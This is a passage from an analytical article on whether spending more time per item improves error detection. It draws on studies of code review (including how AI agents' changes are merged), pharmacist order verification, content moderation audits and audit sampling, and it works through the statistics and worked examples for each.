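Paulk suggests that the strict project's many other checks made up for any weakness in its inspections. That could explain why customers reported almost no problems. It doesn't explain why the fast inspections did so well, because any defect a later check caught would count as one the inspection missed.

### What the Cisco study measured

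The Cisco study covered far more work, with data on 2,500 reviews. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to a teleconferencing product. Their review software recorded the lines of code, the hours spent and the defects logged. SmartBear, which sells the software, analysed the results.

SmartBear judged reviews by the number of defects found per 1,000 lines. This number fell sharply when a review contained more than 200 lines, and also fell as reviewers went faster. According to a figure from the full study quoted on mikeconley.ca, a programmer's blog, reviewers going faster than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87 per cent of cases. SmartBear concluded that reviewers should not exceed 400 to 500 lines an hour, and that anyone going faster than 1,000 lines an hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

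However, nobody knew how many defects the code contained. SmartBear's own rule of thumb is at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines in new code and 20 to 30 in mature code. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the defects in new code could find 15 per 1,000 lines, while one who catches 70 per cent in mature code could find only 14. By SmartBear's measure, the first reviewer did slightly better, despite missing a much larger share of the defects.

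Defects can also slow a review down. Suppose that two reviewers both read at 500 lines an hour, catch every defect, and spend three minutes recording each one. Each of them reviews 200 lines, which takes 24 minutes to read:

| Defects in the code | Total time | Apparent review rate | Defects found per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 minutes | 400 lines an hour | 10 |
| 12 | 60 minutes | 200 lines an hour | 60 |

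The slower review looks six times as effective, although both reviewers read at the same speed and missed nothing.

There is a further difficulty in the arithmetic. The study reports that reviewers generally found about 15 defects an hour. By definition,

defects per 1,000 lines = 1,000 × defects per hour ÷ lines per hour

If reviewers find 15 defects an hour at any speed, they will find 75 per 1,000 lines at 200 lines an hour, 30 at 500 and 15 at 1,000. Dividing a constant hourly rate by reading speed is therefore enough to produce a downward curve like SmartBear's. A second post on mikeconley.ca describes the steady rate as suspicious, since one would expect it to depend on the quality of the code and the reviewer's experience. The steady rate might mean that every extra hour of looking is equally productive, or that people take about four minutes to deal with each defect, however fast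 they read.

SmartBear didn't always treat a low defect count as a bad result. In about 15 per cent of reviews, the author had added notes to guide the reviewer, and these reviews found hardly any defects. Either the authors had caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes had led reviewers to stop thinking for themselves. SmartBear's analysts read 300 of these reviews and decided that the first explanation was right, partly because reviewers often disputed the notes. They may well be correct, but they had to read the reviews to find out, and they don't describe doing the same for the fast reviews.

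The advice to stop after 60 to 90 minutes is less well supported than its popularity suggests. AgileConnection's summary derives the one-hour limit from its limits on size and speed: a reviewer who reviews at most 400 lines, at no more than 400 lines an hour, will finish within an hour. It adds that SmartBear's data and other studies agree, and that concentration generally fades after 60 to 90 minutes, but gives no figures.

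A clear drop in new findings after an hour wouldn't prove that reviewers were tired, because on the search curve described earlier, even a fully alert reviewer finds fewer new defects as the review goes on. The cause matters because a tired reviewer needs a break, while one who has found all she can in one change could move straight on to another.

### Adding reviewers instead of time

A software team can also spend more hours on review by adding people. Porter, Siy and colleagues (1997), in *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*, tested this at Lucent Technologies with developers building software for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months and 88 inspections, they randomly assigned each piece of code one or two teams of one, two or four reviewers. For code with two teams, the researchers also varied whether the programmer had to fix the defects the first team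 found before the second team began.

Four reviewers found no more defects than two, although they spent significantly more hours. A single reviewer working without a second team found fewer, and the researchers stopped using that arrangement after seven inspections. Splitting the same number of people into two teams did not change the number of defects found. Repairing defects between the two teams' inspections brought no clear benefit, and with two reviewers per team it lengthened the typical wait before the final meeting from 10 working days to 20.

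Porter and colleagues also had to count defects per 1,000 lines, but the measure was fairer in their experiment. They assigned the teams at random, so no arrangement should have received more than its share of faulty code, except by chance. They had hoped to estimate the true number of defects with a method that biologists use to count fish. If one reviewer finds 10 defects, another finds 8, and 4 of these appear on both lists, the total is roughly 10 × 8 ÷ 4, or 20. But Lucent's reviewers often had no findings in common, which makes the formula divide by zero.

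That lack of overlap makes the main result puzzling, because when two people find entirely different defects, many more usually remain, and extra reviewers ought to find some of them. Porter and colleagues noticed that larger meetings rejected more of the problems people had reported, and suspect that some of these were real defects. The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit, since only 13 inspections had four reviewers.

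The experiment is strong evidence that more hours of review don't automatically find more defects. It doesn't show whether slower reading finds more, because nobody assigned the reviewers a speed. They generally kept to an in-house limit of 300 lines in at most two hours. Adding a second reviewer may also have quite a different effect from giving the same reviewer a second hour.

The number of defects found also depends heavily on what people count as a defect. Of the problems recorded at Lucent's inspection meetings, only 18 per cent were defects that could make the software fail or work badly. Another 60 per cent concerned readability or coding style, and 22 per cent required no change. If Cisco's reviewers used the word "defect" more loosely, their slow reviews may mainly have produced more comments about style.

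### Quick approval and later defects

Most recent research measures *time to merge* rather than reading speed. The data come from GitHub, a website where programmers store code and review proposed changes. Time to merge is the interval between when someone proposes a change and when someone merges it, meaning that they add it to the shared code. GitHub records both times, so the interval is easy to look up for millions of changes. But as mentioned earlier, it includes time when nobody is looking at the change. At Lucent, a typical 300-line piece of code took about seven person-hours to inspect, spread over about ten working days.

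A long time to merge is therefore almost no evidence of careful review. A very short time is more informative, because nobody can have spent longer reviewing a change than it was open.

McIntosh and colleagues called an approval hasty if it came faster than 200 lines an hour, counting from when the author uploaded the change. For example, approval of a 100-line change was hasty if it came within half an hour of the upload. This measure misses some rushed reviews, such as when a reviewer waits two days and then approves the change in a minute. They took the limit from Kemerer and Paulk's study of people checking their own coursework and applied it to professional programmers reviewing one another's code.

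They then looked at three releases of two open-source programs and counted the defects that developers fixed in each component over the following six months. They controlled for the component's size, its earlier defects and other known warning signs. Components with more hasty approvals had more defects in only one release, while those with more undiscussed changes had more defects in all three.

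In the release where hasty review mattered, the model predicts at least one later defect in a typical component once reviewers have approved a tenth of its changes hastily. McIntosh and colleagues round every fraction up, so "one" may stand for a much smaller expected number. Neglect may explain part of the pattern. Some of the components with the least discussion existed only to support an older version of the software, and a team that has lost interest in a component may both review it less and write worse code for it.

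### Changes that AI agents write

The same records now include many changes by AI agents, which people merge sooner than changes by human programmers. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) traced 2,860 project repositories that had each received changes from both agents and people.

| | May 2025 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories that merged every agent change without human review | 34% | 13% |
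| Merged agent changes without human review | Over 50% | About 12% |
| Merged human changes without human review | About 14% | About 14% |
| Median time to merge, agent changes | About 20 minutes | 2 to 3 hours |
| Median time to merge, human changes | About 5 hours | About 8 hours |

In May 2025 nobody reviewed most of the merged agent changes, so the median of 20 minutes was probably the time for a change that no one had read. As projects began to review more of these changes, the median would have risen even if reviewers worked as fast as before. People may have grown more careful, but the rise doesn't show that they spent several times as long on each agent change.

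How often agents' work gets independent review depends on whether the person who gave the agent its task counts as an independent reviewer. In an average project, someone other than that person took part in reviewing 25 per cent of merged agent changes, while someone other than the author took part in reviewing 48 per cent of human changes. If the agent is treated as the author, the person who set the task also counts as independent, and the figure for agent changes rises to 66 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues regard both readings as defensible. The second is generous, since it counts any trace of that person's involvement as a review, however little they read.

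AI agents also review code. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.02 million reviewed changes from 207 projects and found that several kinds of review involving agents were associated with faster decisions but not with better review. "Faster" here means fewer days from proposal to decision per 1,000 lines changed, so a change approved after one day scores 10 if it has 100 lines and 1 if it has 1,000. Reviews involving agents tended to cover larger changes, so some of the apparent speed may come from size. The quality measure is also limited because it counts warning signs, such as a change of more than 500 lines or a missing description, and not the defects that reviewers missed.

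*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) addresses more directly whether quick merging lets defects through. It compared 2,275 merged agent changes with the same number of human ones from popular Python projects. The differences in time to merge were much smaller than in the broader sample. The largest was for OpenAI's Codex, whose changes merged sooner than human ones in about 60 per cent of random pairings. There was no significant difference for Anthropic's Claude Code.

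Agent changes were no more likely than human ones to introduce a bug that was later traced to them. This is mildly reassuring, but it compares agents with people, not quick approvals with slow ones. Agents mostly received repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are easier to get right and quicker to approve. In one project, a small Codex change to the settings for automated tests passed all 14 automatic checks and merged within about a day, with no recorded discussion. A broader Codex change to the same project took two weeks and several revisions. Comparing their merge times would mostly measure how difficult the changes were.

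## Do pharmacists and content moderators miss more when volume speeds them up?

Pharmacists check doctors' drug orders and the medicines that colleagues pack. Content moderators decide whether posts break a social media platform's rules. In both jobs, employers can easily count how many items each person handles in a shift, but they often don't know how long each one took. Estimating that time from volume means assuming that someone who handles twice as many items spends half as long on each.

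Volume only sets an upper limit on the average time. A pharmacist who verifies 300 orders in an eight-hour shift can't have spent more than 96 seconds on each, but she may have spent much less, since she also answers the phone, advises nurses and eats lunch. In a study published in 2019, researchers recorded pharmacists' screens at a teaching hospital to see how long they really took:

| Complexity of the order | Average review time | Standard deviation |
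|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.0 seconds | 14.4 |
| Moderate | 23.7 seconds | 23.3 |
| High | 18.6 seconds | 23.1 |

At these speeds, 300 orders would take between 40 minutes and two hours. If the number of orders doubled, the pharmacist could spend the same time on each one by spending less time on her other work.

The researchers expected complex orders to take longer, but in their main analysis none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 30 orders in each group and times that varied so widely, the study was probably too small to show whether complexity affects review time. A second version of the analysis found that the most complex orders took longer than the simplest ones. The spread of times for simple orders was almost twice their average, so pharmacists must have passed many of them within a few seconds and spent far longer on a few.

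### Errors per shift and errors per order

Before a hospital gives a patient a drug, a pharmacist usually verifies the order, which includes checking that the drug and dose suit the patient. Gorbach (2013), in *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations*, studied a year of this work by 50 pharmacists. Staff reported 92 errors in 1,887,751 orders, or 4.87 per 100,000. Pharmacy Times, which covered the study when a journal published it in 2015, says the hospital was a large medical centre in Houston and gives the number of errors per 100 shifts. The last column below converts these figures into errors per order, using an assumed average for each group:

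| Orders verified per shift | Assumed average | Errors per 100 shifts | Errors per 100,000 orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 2.58 | 17 |
| 201 to 400 | 300 | 8.44 | 28 |
| More than 400 | 450 | 11.11 | 25 |

The busiest shifts had more than four times as many errors as the quietest, but also about three times as many orders. Their error rate per order was only about 44 per cent higher than on the quietest shifts, and slightly lower than on those in the middle. If the busiest shifts averaged 600 orders instead of 450, their rate would be 19 errors per 100,000 orders, hardly higher than on the quietest shifts.

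However, all three rates in the last column are far above the overall rate of 4.87, so something is wrong with that column. A "shift" in these figures probably means a day, evening or night for the whole department, not one pharmacist's working day. If so, there were about 1,100 shifts in the year and an average of 8.4 errors per 100 shifts, which fits the published figures well. Fifty full-time pharmacists would work roughly 11,000 individual shifts a year, which would make 92 errors less than one per 100 shifts, below even the lowest figure in the table.

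Several pharmacists would then have shared each shift. If five were always on duty, the three rates would be 3.4, 5.6 and 4.9 per 100,000 orders, in line with the overall rate and with the same modest rise and slight fall as before. But staffing probably varied, and a shift with more pharmacists handles more orders and so tends to have more errors, even if nobody is working faster. Gorbach found that error rates differed with the number of pharmacists on duty. Separating haste from volume would require the number of orders and errors in each group, not just the errors per shift.

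The errors were also unevenly spread among the pharmacists. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015) reports that 31 of the 50 had at least one error. If the 92 errors had been distributed among them at random, about 42 would have had one. Some pharmacists may have been more careful, but they may also have verified fewer orders or had colleagues who seldom reported mistakes.

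The larger problem is that reporting was voluntary, so the 92 errors are only those that somebody noticed and chose to report. Kevin Garey, who worked on the study, told Pharmacy Times that its main message was "how remarkably safe" verification was. Tully and Buchan (2009), in *Prescribing errors during hospital inpatient care*, found that pharmacists at an English teaching hospital identified errors in 10.5 per cent of new orders. Even if Houston's doctors made errors only a tenth as often, its pharmacists would have faced about 20,000 of them in the year. To miss only 92, they would have had to catch 99.5 per cent, compared with the 83 per cent that pharmacists caught when an experimenter seeded errors among dispensed medicines, as described below.

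*Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* gives another reason to doubt the Houston rate. It says error rates can exceed 1 per cent when pharmacists check that a filled bottle matches its label. The task is different, but 1 per cent is about 200 times the Houston rate.

### Counting the errors that pharmacists catch

Tully and Buchan counted the errors pharmacists caught, not the ones they missed. On 38 randomly chosen days, pharmacists recorded every prescribing error they found during their normal work, a total of 3,455 errors in 33,012 orders. On the busiest days they found 40 per cent fewer errors than at other times. Each additional chart they checked was associated with a 1.9 per cent fall in the errors they found. At that rate, they would find 17 per cent fewer errors if they checked ten more charts.

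This is better evidence than the Houston figures, since the researchers looked at errors found per order and adjusted for the pharmacist's seniority, the type of ward and the stage of the patient's stay. Stage matters because pharmacists were 41 per cent more likely to identify errors when patients were admitted. But nobody rechecked the orders, so there is no count of what the pharmacists missed. They may also have corrected some errors on busy days without stopping to record them. Finding fewer errors may also partly explain why pharmacists checked more orders on some days, since a pharmacist who finds an error may have to track down the doctor, which leaves less time for other charts.

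Shao, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Workload of pharmacists and the performance of pharmacy services*, used seven years of monthly records from two large hospitals in Taiwan. Pharmacists there both review prescriptions and dispense the drugs, and they handled an average of 52 prescriptions each per working day. When they thought a prescription was wrong, they could suggest a change to the doctor. The table shows how the rates per prescription changed with each extra prescription a pharmacist handled per day:

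| | 2012–2015 | 2016–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| All suggestions | −3.3% | −2.2% |
| Suggestions that doctors rejected | −7.1% | −3.9% |
| Suggestions that doctors accepted | −2.7% | −1.9% |
| Accepted, after an automatic alert | −4.3% | −1.4% |
| Accepted, with no alert | −1.8% | −0.5% (not significant) |
| Accepted, about a doctor's data-entry error | −2.0% | −3.5% |
| Dispensing errors recorded | −3.3% | +0.9% |

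Busier pharmacists made fewer suggestions, and the ones that doctors rejected fell the most. If a rejected suggestion is like a false alarm, this resembles the pattern among radiologists in long sessions, who became faster and flagged fewer healthy women. The comparison is loose because doctors sometimes reject good advice. Pharmacists under pressure may contact the doctor only when they feel sure.

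The software warned pharmacists about problems such as allergies and dangerous drug combinations. One might expect these warnings to protect busy pharmacists from overlooking something, but suggestions that followed an alert fell faster than those pharmacists had thought of themselves. Shao and colleagues conclude that busy pharmacists may fail to review a problem even when the software points it out. Nobody timed how long the pharmacists looked at the alerts, so it isn't clear whether they dismissed them unread or read them and judged them unimportant. (People who see a great many warnings may also get used to them, a problem that returns with requests to approve an AI agent's actions.)

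The last row of the table shows how unreliable such records can be. From 2012 to 2015, pharmacists appeared to make fewer dispensing errors when they were busier. Shao and colleagues call this result "deceptive" and think busy pharmacists reported fewer of their errors, partly because the reporting system was less convenient then. Both hospitals used the same system, yet one recorded about 13 dispensing errors per 10,000 prescriptions and the other about 1. That gap is probably too large to reflect a difference in accuracy alone.

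The same doubt applies to the suggestions. Pharmacists had to file a report for each one, and the hospitals paid up to 100 Taiwanese dollars (about three US dollars) to encourage them. A busy pharmacist could easily phone the doctor, get the prescription changed and skip the report. Some of the fall in suggestions may therefore be due to pharmacists reporting fewer of the ones they made.

Insurance records avoid this problem because they show what a pharmacy dispensed, whether or not anyone reported a mistake. AHRQ PSNet's *Pharmacist workload and pharmacy characteristics* (2010) summarizes, on a US government patient-safety website, a study by Malone and colleagues that combined such records with a survey of pharmacies. The more prescriptions a pharmacy dispensed per pharmacist hour, the greater the risk that it dispensed a potentially unsafe combination of drugs. Some of these combinations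 may have been deliberate, since a doctor can decide that the benefit outweighs the risk. Staffing and automation also predicted how often the combinations occurred, so busy and quiet pharmacies probably differed in ways other than pace.

### Experiments that set the pace

In *Workload, Error Detection, and Experienced Stress in a Simulated Pharmacy Verification Task*, Reilley, Grasha and Schafer (2002) varied the pace of checking. They trained 102 college-aged people, who then spent two hours checking either 72 or 120 simulated prescriptions, which allowed an average of at most 100 or 60 seconds for each. People with the longer list were somewhat less accurate, but they did not report a significantly heavier workload or a worse mood, so asking staff whether they feel rushed may not reveal that they are missing more.

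The faster group had particular trouble with data-entry mistakes. According to a later thesis by Hannah Family (2013), *The effects of mental workload on medicines safety in a community pharmacy*, the experiment used nuts and bolts in medicine bottles in place of medicines, and most of the missed errors were on the labels. Family suggests that some people may have skipped the labels on purpose to finish. If so, they dropped one part of the check rather than checking everything a little less carefully.

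Family's own experiment used real medicines and 104 working pharmacists, along with 93 pharmacy students. Each person checked two sets of 25 items, and 5 of the 50 items contained a seeded error. Most had 25 minutes per set, or a minute per item. (Hospital pharmacists take about 45 seconds for the same kind of check, according to a researcher whom Family consulted.) Both groups worked faster on the second set:

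| | Pharmacists, first set | Pharmacists, second set | Students, first set | Students, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per item | 58 | 51 | 62 | 59 |
| Detection rate | 87% | 78% | 72% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 7.0% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 4.7% |

Both groups sped up, but the pharmacists caught fewer errors and the students caught more. The students were probably still learning the task, and practice can make people both faster and better. The pharmacists' ability to tell errors from sound items (d′) did not change significantly, but their threshold for flagging an error rose, so restoring the seven seconds they had lost per item might not have restored their detection rate.

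Three of the four groups of pharmacists did worse on the second set. The exception was a group of 26 who had no countdown timer, whose detection rate rose from 80 to 90 per cent. The timers may not explain this difference, because over both sets this group caught 85 per cent of errors, while the most similar group with timers caught 83. With only five errors per person, changes between the two sets may mean very little.

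The same caution applies to press reports. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Two thirds of pharmacists miss at least one of five dispensing errors* (2014) reports that an interruption cut accuracy from 90 to 70 per cent. In Family's thesis, those figures match only the second set. In the first set, the interrupted pharmacists were more accurate than the others (90 per cent against 80), and across both sets the difference wasn't significant. The article also reports that pharmacists had 25 minutes for all 50 items, but they had twice that long.

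The two-thirds of pharmacists in the headline may be no more careless than the rest. If every pharmacist had the same 83 per cent chance of catching each error, about 40 of the 103 in the article would have caught all five and 42 would have caught four. The actual numbers were close to this, at 36 and 49, so an employer who ranked these pharmacists by their scores would mostly be ranking them by luck.

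The kind of error mattered far more. Pharmacists missed at most 7 per cent of errors in the contents of a package, such as the wrong drug or strength, but 18 to 50 per cent of errors on the label. One prescription for pethidine, a strong painkiller, was for one or two tablets every four hours, but the label gave the dose as one or two tablets four times a day. Thirty per cent of the pharmacists who checked it didn't notice.

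Someone who looks at a label for a long time may still not compare it with the prescription. Family describes a smaller study by James and colleagues, who asked hospital pharmacists and pharmacy students to draw a diagram of how they check medicines. The pharmacist with the most detailed diagram was the only participant to find every error. She had noted on it which details she compared with the prescription, while another pharmacist, who found 92 per cent of the errors, had not. Comparing two people can't prove much, but many British pharmacists say nobody taught them how to do this check, so their methods probably vary a lot.

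### Asking a second pharmacist

A pharmacy can also add time by having a second person repeat the check. The second check usually catches fewer errors than it would if the two people's misses were unrelated, because some errors are hard for everyone. If two pharmacists each missed 20 per cent of errors and their misses were unrelated, together they would miss 4 per cent. In Family's experiment, pharmacists missed 12 types of error at rates from 0 to 50 per cent, with an average of about 20. At those rates, if all 12 types were equally common, two pharmacists working separately would together miss almost 8 per cent of errors.

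Two pharmacists would miss still more if the second relied on the first. Family cites concerns that a colleague who hears how someone did a check will repeat the same reasoning and make the same mistake, and that people may take less care when they know someone else will check. When a pharmacist has to check her own work, Britain's pharmacy regulator recommends a short "mental break", such as dispensing another prescription first. This adds time between the two checks without making either one longer. In an overview of research by the psychologist Tony Grasha, Pharmacy Times (2002) reports that errors fell by 21 per cent when pharmacists periodically monitored themselves for mistakes.

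*Evaluating the Impact of Pharmacist Dual Verification of Anticancer Therapy* covers about 300,000 orders for cancer drugs at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, between January 2019 and June 2021. A second pharmacist rechecked each order after the first had verified it, and changed 2.6 per cent of them. That is far more than the 4.87 errors per 100,000 that staff reported in Houston, but cancer treatment is more complicated and not every change corrects an error. The most common changes were to the rate (1,962) and the start time (1,219), and a pharmacist might move a start time just to suit the ward.

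These figures can't show what share of errors the second pharmacist caught, because nobody checked the orders a third time. They also don't show how many errors a single pharmacist would let through if she knew nobody would check the orders after her.

### Content moderators

No public data seem to link the time content moderators spend on each post to whether their decision was right, and no published experiment seems to have given working moderators different amounts of time per post. So nobody outside the companies can say how many more mistakes moderators make when their quotas rise. The experiments with pharmacists make some increase plausible, but judging whether a joke is a threat is very different from comparing a label with a prescription.

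Platforms do publish some figures, but for other purposes. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires them to report the median time they take to act on a notice about illegal content. Most of that time can be waiting, as with the time to merge a code change. Platforms must also report how many decisions they reverse after complaints, but that number leaves out mistakes nobody contested.

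A moderator's quota is an even worse guide to time per decision than a pharmacist's workload, because posts vary so much. Suppose a moderator has seven hours to decide 400 posts, an average of 63 seconds each. If 360 are obvious spam and take 10 seconds each, she has six hours left for the other 40, or nine minutes each. If her employer raises the quota to 600 with the same mix, the average falls by a third, to 42 seconds. But the spam still takes 10 seconds a post, so the time for each difficult post falls by 39%, to five and a half minutes. If mistakes are concentrated in the difficult posts, the drop in the average understates how much less time she has to avoid them.

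Measuring the mistakes is just as hard. An employer can have an auditor judge a sample of the same posts again and count every match as correct, but this measures agreement, not accuracy. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts break the rules, and 30 of those use a coded insult that neither the moderator nor the auditor recognises. The moderator removes 60 of the other 70, the auditor would remove all 70, and neither objects to a harmless post. They agree on 990 of the 1,000 posts, so the moderator scores 99 per cent even though she caught only 60 per cent of the posts that break the rules.

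Suppose she now slows down, looks up the insult and removes those 30 posts too. Her detection rate rises to 90 per cent, but the auditor still sees nothing wrong with the posts and marks 30 more of her decisions as errors, so her score falls to 96 per cent. A company that compared speed with audit scores would conclude that taking longer had made her worse. To find out whether time helps, it would have to assign quotas at random and have the posts judged by people who know the language and context and have as much time as they need.

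## With a fixed budget of hours, is it better to check fewer items for longer?

An employer who wants moderators or pharmacists to spend longer on each item must pay for more hours or leave some items unchecked. Auditors leave most items unchecked. A large company may record millions of transactions a year, so an auditor tests a sample and uses it to draw conclusions about the rest. If her hours are fixed, spending longer on each invoice means testing fewer of them.

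### What a sample can reveal

Suppose a share p of transactions contain an error, and the auditor has a chance d of recognising an error in a transaction she samples. The chance that a random sample of n transactions reveals at least one error is

1 − (1 − pd)^n

If 5 per cent of transactions contain an error and a reviewer recognises every error she sees, a sample of 59 gives her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. So if she finds none, she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent.

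Audit firms use samples of about this size. For *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015) surveyed sampling experts at six large firms. For tests of a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment, the firms' usual settings imply samples of 22 to 59 items. A sample of 22 has a 90 per cent chance of revealing a fault that affects one item in ten. HUD OIG (2011), the inspector general of the US housing department, also accepts 90 per cent confidence, a tolerable error rate of 5 or 10 per cent, and no errors in the sample.

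These sample sizes assume that d is 1, or very close to it. In the table that McGraw Hill's *EXHIBIT EB.1 Sample Evaluation Table for 5 Percent Risk of Overreliance* reproduces from the American accountants' institute, 150 items without a fault put the error rate at no more than 2.0 per cent. The formula gives the same answer if the auditor never overlooks a fault. If she overlooks half of them, the limit is about 4 per cent. The assumption matters just as much for a sample of 59 when 5 per cent of items contain an error:

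| Chance of recognising an error (d) | Chance that 59 items reveal at least one | Items needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 59 |
| 80% | 91% | 74 |
| 50% | 78% | 119 |
| 25% | 52% | 239 |

PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American regulator's standard on audit sampling, distinguishes the risk that a sample is unrepresentative from "nonsampling risk", which includes the auditor's failure to recognise an error in a document she has examined. According to the wording in force until 15 December 2026, good planning and supervision can make nonsampling risk negligible. That may be nearly true for checking whether a form has a signature, but it is harder to believe for comparing documents or judging an estimate, given that pharmacists in the experiment described earlier missed 17 per cent of seeded errors in a routine check.

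A larger sample doesn't correct for errors the reviewer misses. In an example from the standard, an auditor finds overstatements of $3,000 in 50 of 1,000 items and projects a total of $60,000. If she recognised only half of the overstatement by value, the projection should have been $120,000. If she sampled 500 items with the same detection rate, her estimate would be more precise but still about half the true total.

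### Many quick checks or a few slow ones

To see how an auditor should divide her time, suppose she has 600 minutes and 2 per cent of the items contain an error. Her chance of recognising an error follows the search curve described earlier, with a ceiling of 80 per cent and an average of five minutes to find a recognisable error:

d(t) = 0.8(1 − e^(−t/5))

where t is the number of minutes she spends examining an item. She may also need some time to set up each check, for example to open the file and find the matching order. The number of errors she can expect to find is the number of items she checks × 0.02 × d(t):

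| Minutes examining each item | Items checked, no set-up | Errors found | Items checked, 3 minutes of set-up | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 300 | 1.58 | 120 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 120 | 1.21 | 75 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 60 | 0.83 | 46 | 0.64 |

Without set-up time, she catches far more errors at the fastest pace. She misses almost three-quarters of the errors in the items she checks, but she checks five times as many items as she would at ten minutes each. She finds errors fastest at the start of each item, so she always finds more by spending another minute on a fresh item than on the current one. This would make the best pace an instant per item, which is impossible in practice because every check has some set-up time, even if it is only the time it takes to work out what the document is.

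With three minutes of set-up, a middle pace wins. If s is the set-up time and τ the average time needed to find a recognisable error, the best t satisfies

e^(t/τ) = 1 + (t + s)/τ

In this example, the auditor should examine each item for about 4.6 minutes. That falls to 2.9 minutes if set-up takes one minute, and rises to 8.7 if it takes fifteen. So if new software gathers the documents for her, she should spend less time examining each item as well as less time preparing, and her manager would have no reason to worry that she was speeding up.

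The best pace doesn't depend on how common errors are, because prevalence doesn't appear in the formula. When errors are rarer, she finds fewer at any pace. Even at two minutes or ten minutes per item, she would still find more than four-fifths as many errors as at the best pace.

This assumes there are always more items to check. If there were only 60, she could spend seven minutes on each one after setting up, and would gain nothing by finishing early.

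### When slower checks are worth more

The calculation treats all errors alike, but some cost far more than others. Suppose one item in 500 also hides a fraud that costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error and takes an average of 20 minutes to find, with the same 80 per cent ceiling. With three minutes of set-up, the pace that prevents the greatest loss is then about eight minutes instead of 4.6, because the fraud is harder to find than the other errors. If it were equally easy to find, the best pace would still be 4.6 minutes, however rare or costly the fraud was.

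If the auditor can tell in advance where a serious error could be, she can do better by focusing there than by slowing down everywhere. Under the PCAOB standard, she should individually examine any item if she can't justify the risk of sampling it, such as one that could by itself distort the accounts by more than the tolerable amount. All six firms in the survey by Christensen and colleagues require or encourage this. She then samples only the smaller items.

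Depth also matters when an error involves several items. Suppose a company pays the same bill twice, under two invoice numbers. Each payment looks correct by itself, and a random sample of 5 per cent of payments has only about a 1 in 400 chance of including both. An auditor who takes one payment and searches for others of the same amount to the same supplier would find the duplicate, but would get through fewer payments. (The actions of an AI agent can be connected in the same way, with each one harmless alone.)

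Checking more items, or spending longer on each one, won't catch some errors. If a company has left unpaid bills out of its records, an auditor won't find them by sampling the bills it did record. The PCAOB standard suggests looking at later payments instead, since they may reveal debts that the company should have recorded.

### Auditors under time pressure

Audit firms usually set a time budget for each part of an audit, so researchers have tested what happens when auditors have less time for a task. *The Effects of Time Pressure and Audit Program Structure on Audit Performance* (McDaniel, 1990) found that auditors under more time pressure worked less effectively but more efficiently. Whether that is a good result depends on what the firm does with the time saved. Suppose an auditor can find 8 of the 10 errors in a file in an hour, or 6 of them in half an hour. If she spends the second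 half hour on a similar file, she finds 12 errors in the hour instead of 8. If the firm instead charges the client for half an hour less, it has saved money but missed two more errors.

Later experiments by Choo and Glover found that auditors' judgement improved as pressure rose from low to moderate. Perry (2015) also concludes that time pressure improves audit judgement, but that a heavy workload does not. One explanation is the Yerkes–Dodson law, the theory that people perform best under moderate stress. But almost any result can fit that theory unless researchers define moderate pressure beforehand. A tight time limit might also help by making auditors skip irrelevant details.

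Time pressure may do more harm when the work is difficult. *Time pressure, task complexity, and audit effectiveness* reports a field experiment with 63 public accountants in which time pressure and task complexity together reduced effectiveness. The accountants and their firms were not randomly selected, and the sample is too small to show how much pressure is too much.

People who run short of time in an experiment mostly have to work faster, but at work they can also sign off a test they haven't finished, for example. *Auditor time budget pressure* (1996) reports that practising auditors engaged in such "dysfunctional behaviour" much more often when they thought their time budgets were close to unattainable. If so, a small cut may do little damage when the budget is generous but a great deal when it is already tight.

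Auditors can also work extra hours without recording them, to avoid seeming slow, which distorts any study that relies on recorded hours. Suppose one audit takes 100 hours and catches 60 per cent of errors, while a similar one takes 140 hours and catches 70 per cent. The real gain is a quarter of a percentage point per extra hour. If the second auditor records only 110 hours, the gain appears to be a full point per extra hour. If she records 100, the audits appear to have taken equally long, and a researcher would see no benefit from spending longer. The firm may then use the false figure to set next year's budget, which gives the next auditor the same reason to hide her hours.

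### Do longer audits lead to better accounts?

Nobody knows how many errors remain in a company's published accounts, so researchers look for signs that managers have made the figures look better than they should. The usual measure starts with *accruals*, the difference between a company's profit and the cash its operations brought in. Accruals are normal, since a company can count a sale as income before the customer pays. But managers can also use them to inflate profits, for example by assuming that every customer will pay. Researchers predict a company's accruals from its size, sales and equipment, and treat the unexplained part, called abnormal or discretionary accruals, as a sign of possible manipulation. If a company has accruals of 4 million and the prediction is 3 million, the abnormal part is 1 million, which may reflect manipulation or just an unusual business.

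*Audit effort and earnings management* (Caramanis and Lennox, 2008) examined the hours auditors worked on 9,738 audits in Greece between 1994 and 2002. When auditors worked fewer hours, abnormal accruals were more often positive than negative, and the positive ones were larger. Companies were also more likely to manage their earnings upwards to avoid reporting a loss. An Italian study, *Does Mandatory IFRS Adoption Affect Audit Hours and the Effectiveness to Constrain Earnings Management?*, likewise found that after Italy adopted international accounting standards, abnormal accruals were lower where auditors worked more hours.

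Auditors spend more time on clients they distrust, and Cho, Ki and Kwon (2017) treat the hours on each audit in Korea as a sign of how the auditors responded to that client's risk. As with the hard errors described earlier, a simple comparison could therefore easily make longer audits look worse, even if the extra hours helped. Caramanis and Lennox's results persisted after they allowed for hours and earnings management to affect each other. Such adjustments depend on assumptions that are hard to test, but the bias they address would mostly hide a benefit of longer audits rather than create one.

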